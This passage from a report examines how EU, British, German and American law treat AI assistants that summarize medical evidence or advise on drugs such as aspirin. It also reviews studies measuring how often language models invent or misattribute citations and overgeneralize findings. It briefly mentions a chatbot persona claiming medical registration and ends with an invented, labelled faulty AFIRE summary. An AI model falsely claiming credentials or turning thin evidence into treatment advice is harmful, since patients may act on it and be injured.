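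An assistant that synthesizes literature writes new text about the studies it retrieves, so it almost certainly does more than a simple search. It stays outside device law because it does not act for the benefit of an individual patient. The guidance lists scientific literature, medical atlases and generic treatment pathways as examples of content that software can provide without doing so. Device law does cover decision support software, because it combines medical knowledge with one patient's data to recommend something for that patient. This applies whether or not the user is a doctor.

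### The *Snitem* ruling on prescription software

The EU's highest court had already considered patient-specific software in 2017. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, and Philips France had challenged a French rule that programs that help doctors prescribe must pass a national certification. Philips sold a program for intensive care and anesthesia that warned doctors about contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. It already carried the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. If the program was a medical device, France could not require a second approval.

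In its *Snitem* judgment of 7 December 2017, the Court of Justice held that a software function is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data for purposes such as detecting contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. According to Minssen, Mimler and Mak, who study health and technology law, this was the court's first decision on whether stand-alone software is a medical device.

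The court looked at what the software was for. A program that compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering, and automatically analyzes the result, has a medical purpose. A program that only stores and transmits records, or repeats the contraindications in a drug's leaflet, does not. The judges thought it irrelevant that the program never touches the patient, because EU legislators had focused on a product's purpose rather than how it produces its effect. If a program has several modules, only the medical ones need a CE mark.

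An AI assistant can tell every user that aspirin's leaflet warns about bleeding with anticoagulants. If it instead reads a patient's medication list, finds apixaban and warns about the combination, it does what the Philips program did. The FDA can exempt software that gives this warning to a cardiologist, but the EU treats software with the same function as a medical device.

*Snitem* interpreted a directive that the Medical Device Regulation has since replaced. The ruling still matters because the new definition covers everything the court relied on and adds prediction and prognosis.

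### Risk classes under Rule 11

If software counts as a device, its maker must then determine its risk class. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, the class depends mainly on the harm that could result from decisions based on the software's information.

| What a decision based on the software could cause | Class | Who checks the product before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent harm to health | III | An independent notified body |
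| Serious harm to health, or surgery | IIb | An independent notified body |
| Less serious harm, where the decision concerns diagnosis or treatment | IIa | An independent notified body |
| The software does not inform such decisions or monitor the body | I | Usually only the maker |

Read literally, the rule would put advice about aspirin in Class III, because the wrong choice could lead to a fatal bleed or heart attack. The same is true of advice about many other drugs. The Coordination Group's guidance is less strict. Its table also accounts for how strongly the software influences a decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Software that only informs a clinician's management of a patient is generally in Class IIa, and software that drives the management of a critical condition is in Class IIb. An assistant that answers request 4 would probably belong in one of those two classes,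 and in either case the maker could not certify the product on its own.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Rule 11 puts most software that informs treatment in Class IIa or above, where outside assessment is required, so most assistants that count as devices will be high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of training data, keep automatic logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. Much of this overlaps with device law, and the act lets makers combine the paperwork. The act doesn't change which assistants count as devices.

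These duties also won't apply for some time. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first formal amendments to the act took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the deadline for some products, including medical devices, moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The new deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so a company selling a chatbot for that purpose could face the earlier deadline. A simpler duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Makers must design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

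### Britain protects the title of doctor

Section 49 of the Medical Act 1983 makes it an offense, punishable by a fine, to "wilfully and falsely" pretend to be a physician, surgeon or general practitioner, or to use a title that implies registration as a doctor. The Act contains no general ban on diagnosing illness or giving medical advice without a license. This approach goes back to the Medical Act of 1858, whose stated aim was to help people tell qualified practitioners from unqualified ones and leave the choice to them.

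Only registered doctors may hold certain hospital posts, sign medical certificates that the law requires, or recover a fee for medical advice in court. Other statutes restrict who may perform particular acts, including dentistry and prescribing prescription-only medicines. The Cancer Act 1939 bans most public advertisements that offer advice on treating cancer, which could apply to a carelessly worded advertisement for a chatbot. In England, services set up to give urgent medical advice by phone or email must register with the Care Quality Commission, the country's care regulator. But an unregistered person who tells a neighbor to stop taking aspirin, without pretending to be a doctor, commits no offense under the Medical Act.

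Under this law, Stetina could probably have given her consultations in Britain without a license. Emilie, the Character.AI psychiatrist, would pose a greater legal risk because its output included a claim to be registered with Britain's General Medical Council. A prosecutor would still have to show that someone pretended "wilfully", which is difficult if the model generated the claim during a chat and nobody at the company knew. California's AB 489 avoids this problem by covering titles that appear in an AI system's "functionality".

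### Germany restricts the activity

From 1869, Germany had a system much like Britain's, in which anyone could treat the sick and the law protected only the title of physician. Since the Heilpraktiker law of 1939, anyone who is not a physician has needed a permit to practice medicine, which the law defines as any professional or commercial activity to identify, cure or relieve disease in people. A *Heilpraktiker* is a healer who has this permit but no medical license. Someone who practices without a permit can go to prison for up to a year.

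The definition is as broad as Pennsylvania's, but German courts have narrowed it to activities that require medical knowledge and could endanger health. In 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a spiritual healer who laid hands on people and made no diagnoses did not need a permit. One danger was that clients might neglect proper treatment, but the court thought the healer could address this by telling them that the sessions did not replace a doctor.

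A disclaimer therefore helped the healer more than it helped Stetina in Indiana. It would probably help an AI assistant less, because nobody expects a spiritual healer to give a medical opinion on aspirin and an anticoagulant. Advice to stop one of them requires medical knowledge and can be dangerous. As in the United States, it is harder to say whether a company practices medicine when its software gives the advice. The permit rules are written for human applicants, who must be at least 25 and satisfy a health authority that their work would not endanger the public.

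### What the British regulator and its commission said about chatbots

British law leaves most advice unrestricted, so regulation depends more on device law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces it, and the rules in England, Wales and Scotland still derive from the directive that the court applied in *Snitem*. MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) says that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model a company has adapted or directed toward medical purposes probably is.

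The agency explained this reasoning in more detail in its July 2026 guidance on software that listens to consultations and writes notes, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (MHRA, 2026). Under the guidance, software that only reproduces a medical text is not a device, however useful a doctor finds it, and neither is software that only summarizes a consultation. If the same product offers optional "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments, it is a device, even with a warning on the screen. Marketing alone can also make a summarizing tool a device, for example if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". OpenEvidence's claim to help clinicians make "high-stakes clinical decisions" would carry a similar risk in Britain.

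The agency also rejects general disclaimers when a company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, and it regards warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk. However, a model does not automatically acquire a new purpose if it occasionally operates outside its original one. The agency expects makers to design their products to behave as described, and to consider what a reasonable user would think the product is for.

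Doctors have objected to how the MHRA treats summaries. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* notes that suppliers of note-taking software previously had to register it as a Class I device to join an approved National Health Service list. The objection has some merit, because a summary that leaves out an allergy can harm a patient without recommending anything. Similarly, a summary of AFIRE that omits its exclusions can mislead someone whose stent once clotted.

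In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop for companies, clinicians, regulators and patient representatives on where a language model's output becomes medical. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* stresses that the views it records are not agency policy. Participants thought "You have this disease" was medical advice but "You may have this disease" was not, because the second leaves the decision to the user. They also thought telling someone to walk 10,000 steps a day was lifestyle advice for most people but could be medical advice for a patient taking an obesity drug.

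The distinction between "may have" and "have" seems too easy to exploit. "You may want to stop taking aspirin" could lead to the same bleed or heart attack as "Stop taking aspirin", and FDA's discussion paper sensibly gives such wording less weight. The workshop was more persuasive about incentives. If regulated products refuse questions outside their tested purpose, users can get answers from general chatbots without such limits. Participants therefore strongly recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. That would protect patients, but it would also shield regulated products from competition, and two of the participating companies sell AI for health care.

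The independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up, published its recommendations in September. Under its plan for staged authorization, companies would first deploy new models under close supervision and earn fuller approval later. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's plates. The commission also wants continuous monitoring after launch and stronger enforcement powers. The announcement does not specifically address consumer chatbots. The recommendation most likely to affect them is to update the legal definition of a medical device so that companies know when software counts as one. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes this recommendation, along with concerns that many companies classify their own AI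 products as low-risk.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance does not itself change the definition. The agency's plainest public comment on chatbots is still from November 2025, when its director of strategy, Ed Middleton, told Digital Health that they can help with general information but should not replace a professional's advice (*One in four UK patients using AI and social media*, 2025).

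### The five requests in the EU and Britain

Under the British title rule, an assistant may answer requests 1 to 4 and write the plan in request 5, as long as nobody wilfully presents it as a registered doctor. This applies regardless of the assistant's accuracy or the user's medical history. However, only an authorized prescriber may change a prescription for the anticoagulant.

The EU software rule separates the requests much earlier. A product that only answers requests 1 and 2 provides scientific literature about groups of patients and is not a device. Answering request 3 probably makes it one. A feature that reads a user's age, test results and drugs and works out which trial evidence applies to them processes data for the benefit of an individual patient. The company would have a better defense if it sold a general chatbot without making medical claims and the user typed those facts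 into it.

A product intended to answer request 4 or write the plan in request 5 is a device, and so is software intended to change prescriptions. British law would probably classify these products as devices too, although it might put some treatment advice in a lower class than Rule 11 does. Britain can therefore be stricter with software than with people. A neighbor may advise someone to stop taking aspirin, but a company must comply with device law before selling a product intended to give that advice.

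The EU's answers stay the same if the cardiologist makes the requests. Request 3, which FDA would probably exempt when a cardiologist makes it, still involves matching one patient's data to medical knowledge. An American company that built its product around FDA's exemption could need a certificate from a notified body before offering the same feature to a cardiologist in Paris.

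## Warnings, learned intermediaries and liability for wrong information

Medical boards and device regulators can order a company to stop selling an assistant, but a patient harmed by a wrong answer about aspirin has to sue for compensation. American courts have little experience with software that gives medical advice, so lawyers on both sides cite older cases about drug makers that failed to warn of a risk and publishers that printed dangerous mistakes.

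### How a drug maker meets its duty to warn

A company that sells a dangerous product must usually warn the people who use it. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can warn the prescribing clinician instead. Courts trace the rule to *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1966), a case about a patient whose eyesight was damaged after she took chloroquine. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the patient's doctor a "learned intermediary" between her and the manufacturer. The company still lost because it had not adequately warned her doctors.

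Justice Groban (2024), in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, explained for the California Supreme Court how the doctrine works today:

1. The maker must warn doctors about real risks that the medical community doesn't generally know. It need not mention negligible or speculative ones.
2. The doctor weighs the warning against the patient's condition and tells the patient whatever matters to the decision.
3. If the maker warned the doctor properly and the doctor did not tell the patient, the patient can sue the doctor but not the maker.
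4. If the maker did not warn the doctor properly, the patient can sue the maker, but must prove that the product caused the injury and that the missing warning made a difference.

The rule exists mainly because doctors understand both the drug and the patient. Groban added that patients who receive highly technical warnings directly may react in ways that endanger their lives. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a 1998 summary of the law that many courts consult, adopts the same rule but requires the maker to warn the patient directly if it has reason to know that no health care provider will be in a position to act on the warning.

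The last step is often the hardest for patients. Michelle Himes received electroconvulsive therapy 26 times for severe depression. She says her doctor warned her only about short-term memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the machine, never told him it could cause permanent brain damage and amnesia. Somatics replied that the doctor would have recommended the treatment anyway, an argument that defeats such claims in many states.

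California's court rejected that argument. A patient there can also win by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment. The jury must take into account that the doctor would still have recommended it, and cannot rely on what the patient says with hindsight.

### Exceptions for vaccines, contraceptives and advertised drugs

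Courts have made exceptions to the learned intermediary rule where the clinician played little or no part in choosing the treatment. In 1970 a nurse at a Texas public health clinic gave a polio vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes, who then developed polio. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), the Fifth Circuit held that Wyeth had a duty to warn her parents because the company had reason to know that clinics would give the vaccine without anyone weighing the risks for each child.

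*MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985) concerned a woman who had a stroke after about three years on the contraceptive pill. The highest court in Massachusetts required the maker to warn users directly, since women largely chose the pill themselves and might see a doctor about it only once a year. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to Norplant, a contraceptive implant that Wyeth had advertised to women on television and in magazines. The court held that a company that advertises a drug to the public must also warn the public, even though a doctor prescribes it. Few states have followed New Jersey.

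West Virginia went further and rejected the whole learned intermediary doctrine in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007), largely because drug companies had begun advertising to patients. The legislature restored the doctrine by statute in 2016.

The learned intermediary doctrine generally does not apply to drugs that people buy without a prescription. The maker of low-dose aspirin therefore has to warn the buyer on the package, while the maker of apixaban can warn the cardiologist who prescribes it.

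### An assistant that a doctor uses

When a cardiologist asks an AI assistant whether a patient on apixaban should stop taking aspirin, the maker of apixaban still has to warn the cardiologist about bleeding. The legal position of the assistant's maker is less certain. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) think the learned intermediary doctrine may protect the AI company from claims that it failed to warn the patient, because the doctor still exercises independent judgment. They cite no ruling that has applied the doctrine to an AI developer.

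If a court did apply the learned intermediary doctrine, the company would have to tell the cardiologist about the assistant's weaknesses. Most doctors probably know that language models can invent references, so that risk might not need a warning. They are less likely to know that a particular assistant tends not to mention when a trial stopped early. A company that found this in testing would be wise to disclose it.

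Courts developed the learned intermediary doctrine for prescription drugs and devices, but a literature assistant for doctors may be on the market because it meets FDA's four criteria and is not a device. That would make the doctrine harder for the company to invoke. A judge could still extend it by analogy, since both the doctrine and FDA's criteria depend on a clinician who can check the product's output.

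*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on AI and misdiagnosis in pediatrics, argues that the learned intermediary doctrine depends on the doctor being well placed to judge the risk. But when a model supports a fluent answer with invented evidence, the developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect the failure. *Beyond Automation* accepts the doctrine as a "useful analogy" but considers it strained when a clinician cannot independently verify what a system did.

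This objection is stronger for software that reads scans than for a tool that cites AQUATIC, which the cardiologist can open and read. The doctrine covers only warnings, so a patient could still claim that the company designed the assistant badly.

### An assistant that a patient uses alone

When a patient asks the same question at home, no clinician stands between the patient and the company. Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the reason for protecting the company then disappears and that it owes its duty directly to the patient. As an example, they describe a study in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, which together can cause dangerously low blood pressure. A prescriber would have recognized the problem, but a patient probably would not.

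*Reyes* and the Restatement support that conclusion, and *Perez* would strengthen it against a company that advertises a health assistant to the public. But those authorities concern drugs, and no court has yet held that they extend to chatbots. The suits against OpenAI may produce the first rulings on that question.

The kind of claim a court allows also matters. In a negligence claim, the patient must prove that a reasonably careful company would have known about the risk and warned of it. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. In California, it is enough that the maker did not adequately warn of a risk it knew about or could have discovered from the best scientific knowledge of the time.

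The patient would still have to prove causation. Suppose a patient with a recent stent stops taking aspirin on an AI assistant's advice and has a heart attack. Under a test like the one in *Himes*, the patient would have to show that a prudent person with a better warning would not have followed the advice. This may be easier than it was for Himes, because no doctor recommended stopping the aspirin. The company would reply that the patient ignored its notice to consult a doctor.

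### A patient who brings an AI summary to a doctor

A patient may also take the assistant's summary to an appointment. The doctor then becomes an intermediary after the fact, although the AI company never warned the doctor. If the doctor reads the summary, examines the patient and makes the wrong decision, the company can argue that the doctor's judgment caused the harm. That argument won't help the company if the summary had already led the patient to stop taking aspirin before the appointment.

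Etkin and Joralemon suggest that doctors may eventually have a legal duty to ask patients about such advice. The duty would come from ordinary malpractice law, which requires doctors to act as a reasonably prudent doctor in the same specialty would. American accreditation standards already call for clinicians to ask patients which drugs and supplements they take. But a patient who has stopped taking aspirin, or is thinking about stopping, may not mention it in reply.

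Etkin and Joralemon recommend asking patients at intake whether they have used a chatbot for advice on symptoms or medications. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI, while 30% believed that most patients use it. Doctors could fairly object that patients have always brought in advice from websites and relatives, and that appointments are short. They answer that a chatbot tailors its advice to the patient, and that patients tend to resist correction of advice they obtained themselves. Asking takes a few seconds, so it seems medically sensible even if no court ever requires it.

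### Could a model be the learned intermediary?

A drug maker might one day argue that it met its duty by warning the software. The law firm Winston & Strawn considers a version of this idea in *A New Intermediary*. If drug makers expect AI systems to read drug information directly from their databases, they may have to write warnings in a format that suits those systems. The question is fairly practical because some of Utah's pilots could eventually supply drugs without human review.

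A learned intermediary need not be a doctor. In *Stevens v. Novartis* (2010), Montana's Supreme Court cited decisions that treated nurses who gave vaccines as learned intermediaries. The nurse in *Reyes* did not qualify because she made no individual assessment. A model can take a patient's history and compare it with a warning, so it might be able to make that assessment.

A patient can sue a doctor who fails to pass on a drug warning, but cannot sue an AI model. If a court accepted the model as a learned intermediary without making its company liable for the model's mistakes, the drug maker would escape liability and the patient might have no one to sue. Courts should therefore be slow to treat models as intermediaries. The Restatement also refers to health care providers, and a program is not one in any ordinary sense.

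### Mushroom guides, textbooks and aeronautical charts

An AI company might argue that it resembles a publisher more than a drug maker. In 1988 two people ate poisonous wild mushrooms after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose safe ones, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

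In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), Judge Sneed ruled for the publisher, writing for the Ninth Circuit. He reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not, and that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. He also held that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy. The publisher doesn't have to warn readers that the book may be incomplete either, because it could not know what to warn about without checking the contents.

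Niemeyer (1988) had reached a similar result in a medical case, *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co*. Brenda Jones, a nursing student, consulted a nursing textbook and then injured herself by treating constipation with a hydrogen peroxide enema. The judge dismissed her claims against the publisher, whose editors had read the text only for clarity and organization.

The reasoning in *Jones* helps an AI company less than the result does. The publisher won because somebody else had written the dangerous passage, and the judge noted that a publisher would be liable for what its own employees wrote. He added that an author's liability is "not firmly defined" and depends on the type of publication, its audience, whether the error caused the injury and whether the harm was foreseeable. An AI company cannot point to an outside author when its own model generated the summary. Its position is closer to that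 of the person who wrote the textbook, and the ruling did not decide the claim against her.

Publishers of aeronautical charts have lost such cases. *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) followed a plane crash. The legal blog post *Spatial Products* (2008) explains that the publisher had used Federal Aviation Administration data to draw a chart of a landing procedure. The Ninth Circuit treated the chart as a product, and a California court did the same with a chart that omitted the highest ground near a landing site.

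Sneed distinguished the charts from the mushroom encyclopedia by comparing the charts to a compass, which guides its user directly, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. He also suggested, without deciding, that software might be treated like the compass if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

A summary of the aspirin trials partly resembles both a chart and a textbook. Like a chart, it turns other people's technical data into a form that someone can act on, and omitting that AFIRE excluded patients with a past stent clot is a little like leaving a hill off the chart. But its reader, like a textbook's, still has to decide whether the trials apply to them. The comparison with a chart is much stronger for software such as UpDoc's insulin calculator, which works much like a compass because it takes in a patient's own data and tells the patient what to do.

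The Florida ruling on Character.AI similarly separated the app's design from its ideas. Under a proposal in a Lawfare essay, courts would stop asking whether something is tangible and instead apply the principles behind product liability law, even to information that a language model generates. This would suit software better than a test designed for tires and insecticides. But it would not remove Sneed's worry that strict liability for words discourages useful speech, a worry that applies to summaries of medical research as much as to books.

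### Does Section 230 protect a summary?

Section 230, which protects websites from liability for other people's content, would be a much stronger defense if it applied. It would probably protect the maker of an assistant that displays a trial's abstract unchanged, even if the abstract were wrong, because the investigators wrote the words. It may not cover a summary, which consists of sentences the investigators never wrote.

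Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects AI tools that evaluate or summarize content, which Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) calls "an issue of first impression". A federal court in California held in 2024 that a platform can moderate posts with generative AI without losing its Section 230 protection. In two cases against Meta, decided in 2024 and in March 2026, the same court distinguished publishing advertisements from contributing to their content. Whether Meta's tools had contributed enough to remove the protection was a question of fact.

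Many lawyers expect AI companies to lose the argument that Section 230 protects them. An expert told Fortune (2025) that the protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content" and pointed out that Character.AI had not raised Section 230 in its defense. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Eugene Volokh discussed why the statute does not protect AI-generated content. A company would also have trouble arguing both that an answer is its own speech and that it is somebody else's content.

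The source of a mistake could still matter. If an assistant quotes Dromas and colleagues' confident conclusion about deaths, its maker can blame their review, but the maker has no third party to blame if the assistant turns a cautious finding into a confident one.

### Whether a disclaimer defeats reliance

One of the few rulings on AI disclaimers concerns a false summary. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and it wrongly said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), Walters lost his defamation suit partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could not open the link to the complaint, and a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Walters also had no evidence of what a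 careful company would have done differently.

The ruling depends heavily on who read the summary. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the journalist knew about the underlying lawsuit, had experience with ChatGPT's mistakes and established within an hour and a half that the summary was false. A cardiologist with access to the trials is in a similar position, but a patient deciding whether to take aspirin tonight usually is not.

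In July 2026, a Delaware judge was less receptive to disclaimers in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Robert Starbuck, an activist, alleges that Google's AI products generated false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. Google argued that no reasonable person would rely on the output, given its warnings about accuracy. Judge Adams (2026) let the case continue because the court did not yet know how the warnings were worded, how prominent they were or whether the relevant users had seen them. Starbuck also claims that he told Google about false statements before the ones he is suing over appeared.

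Both are defamation cases, and a court hearing an injury claim would ask somewhat different questions. They still suggest that a health company should be ready to prove what notice a particular user saw. A sentence in the terms of service is weak evidence of that. A reply such as "I don't know whether you have ever had a clot in a stent, and that could change the answer" warns the user about the actual risk. Earlier complaints would also hurt a company, because they show it knew about a problem.

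### A doctor's liability for following or ignoring an assistant

A cardiologist who relies on a wrong answer from AI usually remains responsible for the decision. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts treat current AI as a tool. A doctor who negligently follows a flawed recommendation can be sued for malpractice, just like one who misreads a test. The hospital that employs the doctor can also be sued. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a review of the scholarship, describes a proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues to divide liability based on how the software works. The maker would be liable for autonomous AI that clinicians used properly, while clinicians would remain liable when they could evaluate the AI's output independently.

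Ignoring an assistant may become risky too. If a type of tool becomes accurate and common enough, a patient could argue that a reasonable doctor would have used it. OpenEvidence is already used by enough clinicians to make that argument plausible, but wide use alone doesn't prove that careful practice requires a tool. For the aspirin question, the guidelines matter more, because a doctor who kept a stable patient on both drugs for years without a reason would have difficulty defending that choice even if no assistant had advised against it.

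In a 2019 article in *JAMA*, Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that malpractice law gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm standard care, because they take on more legal risk if they depart from it on a program's advice. An experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in which about 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation, partly supports this argument. Accepting advice to give standard care made a doctor look more reasonable, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. However, the participants read short scenarios and did not serve on a real jury, and public attitudes to AI may have changed since.

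Etkin and Joralemon advise doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a tool's suggestion. For the aspirin patient, a note that the stent is four years old and has never clotted would show that the cardiologist had checked the tool's answer against the relevant facts.

### The five requests in an injury suit

If an assistant correctly tells a user to stop taking aspirin and no harm follows, the user has nothing to sue for, even if the reply broke a state's conduct rule.

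A patient who was harmed would have the weakest claim over request 1. *Winter* and free speech law would make a court reluctant to impose strict liability for a general summary, and it was the patient who applied the summary to their own case. The company could still be liable for negligence as the summary's author, but the law on that point is less settled. Much the same applies to request 2, unless the company knew that its assistant regularly overstated thin evidence about older patients.

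Request 3 gives the patient a better claim, because the company can foresee that someone who supplies their age, test results and drugs will act on the reply. An answer to request 4, or a plan in answer to request 5, looks less like a book and more like a product that guides its user. If the software changes the prescription itself, the company can hardly argue that it only published information.

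When the cardiologist makes the requests, the patient's most obvious claim is against the cardiologist. The company has a better argument that the cardiologist was a learned intermediary, at least for requests 1 to 4 and a written plan. That argument is much weaker if the software changes the prescription before the cardiologist has seen the recommendation.

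## How accurately language models summarize medical studies

How often an AI assistant gets the aspirin trials wrong depends on what counts as an error. It might cite a trial that doesn't exist, or cite AFIRE correctly but omit which patients the trial excluded. Researchers measure these errors separately, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Measure | Question | How researchers usually score it |
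|---|---|---|
| Existence | Do the cited papers exist? | Look up each reference in a database such as PubMed |
| Support | Does the cited source back the claim attached to it? | Split the answer into claims and compare each with its source |
| Faithfulness | Does the summary contain only what its sources support? | Compare the summary with the whole study and note additions and changes |
| Completeness | Does the summary include the facts a reader needs? | Check it against experts' list of key facts |
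| Overgeneralization | Does the summary state a result more broadly than the study warrants? | Compare the wording of the two conclusions |
| Weighing | When studies conflict, does the overall conclusion reflect how strong each one is? | Compare it with a guideline or an expert review |

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that an ordinary list of citations often shows only that the sources exist, and not always reliably. It is harder to score whether a summary is complete than whether its sources exist, but completeness matters legally because the FDA expects the information behind exempt software for clinicians not to omit material facts.

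Published rates of invented content range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries.

### Whether the sources support the claims

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of whether sources support the claims models make. The researchers put 222 clinical questions to 14 models and gave each model the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. Software checked that each quote appeared in the guideline, and another model judged whether the quotes fully supported the claim. The judging model's verdicts agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims.

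| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims the quotes fully support | Same, after a search for missing quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most failures, the quote supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a doctor should tell a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week. Its quote supported the aspirin and the dose but not the starting date. Of about 7,000 claims with a genuine quote, only two contradicted the quote. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) found that 1% of 200 sampled claims from a system built to trace its evidence conflicted with the abstract they cited.

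The last column shows that the missing evidence was usually in the guideline sections the model had already read. The low scores for Opus 5 and Kimi K3 therefore mostly mean that their answers are hard to check, not that they are wrong. But the test was easy, because the researchers used questions that the guidelines could answer. A claim can also match a guideline and still be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

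An earlier project, SourceCheckup, set a harder task because the models had to find their own sources. Its developers described the first results in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). They asked five models 1,200 questions and used GPT-4 to check whether the sources supported each statement. They had first confirmed that GPT-4 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. For the best model, GPT-4 with web search, the sources failed to support up to 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

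GPT-4 did worst on questions from a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for help. Its sources fully supported only 30% of its answers to those questions. The forum's users are more like a patient making request 3 or 4 than a cardiologist making request 1. Models have surely improved since 2024, but Zhang and colleagues tested them on professional questions and supplied the sources, so their results don't show how much better current models do with the public's questions.

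Invented references have become much less common since models began to search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT made up all five references on a medical topic, and a 2024 test in which invented references ranged from 28.6% for GPT-4 to 91.4% for Google's Bard. But the same paper found that models with web search still invent some references. Small mistakes are more common. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used orthopedic guidelines, found that only 49.34% of the model's citations were correct in every detail, though it counted a typing error the same as a wrong title.

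*Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of deep research tools, warns that working links to relevant pages can hide factual errors.

### How small error rates add up

If the sources support each claim in an answer with probability p, independently of the other claims, then they support all n claims with probability pⁿ. For ten claims, this is about 60% when p = 0.95 and about 90% when p = 0.99.

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per answer, and its quotes fully supported 75.6% of its claims. If its errors were independent, its quotes would fully support every claim in about half of its answers (0.756^2.4 ≈ 0.51). With the missing quotes added, that share would be about 83%.

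Real errors probably cluster, however. An assistant that misreads AFIRE as a trial of aspirin alone may get every sentence about AFIRE wrong and still describe AQUATIC correctly. Errors also cluster because some questions are harder than others. SourceCheckup's figures fit this pattern. It found support for 70% of statements, and just over half of answers had no unsupported statements. If errors were independent, those figures would imply that a typical answer contained about two statements, but medical answers usually contain more. When errors cluster, more answers are free of errors than the formula predicts, but the flawed answers contain more errors on average.

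The formula also gives every claim equal weight, although leaving out a sentence about clotted stents could harm a patient and getting AFIRE's publication year wrong would not.

### When a summary turns into a recommendation

A summary can cite the right trial, report the right numbers and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested 10 models for this by comparing 4,900 of their summaries with the original texts. Most were summaries of abstracts from leading medical and science journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. Two coders looked for three kinds of change:

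- **A result about some people becomes a statement about everyone.** One study found that patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had more clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" after such surgery.
- **The past tense becomes the present.** A study reported that drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
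- **A finding becomes a recommendation.** The authors of one study wrote that their results supported a Mediterranean diet for people with heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors and patients should consider it "a preferred dietary approach".

The following summary of AFIRE is invented to show all three:

> *Made-up example of a faulty summary:* AFIRE shows that anticoagulants alone protect heart patients better than anticoagulants with aspirin. Patients who take both should stop the aspirin.

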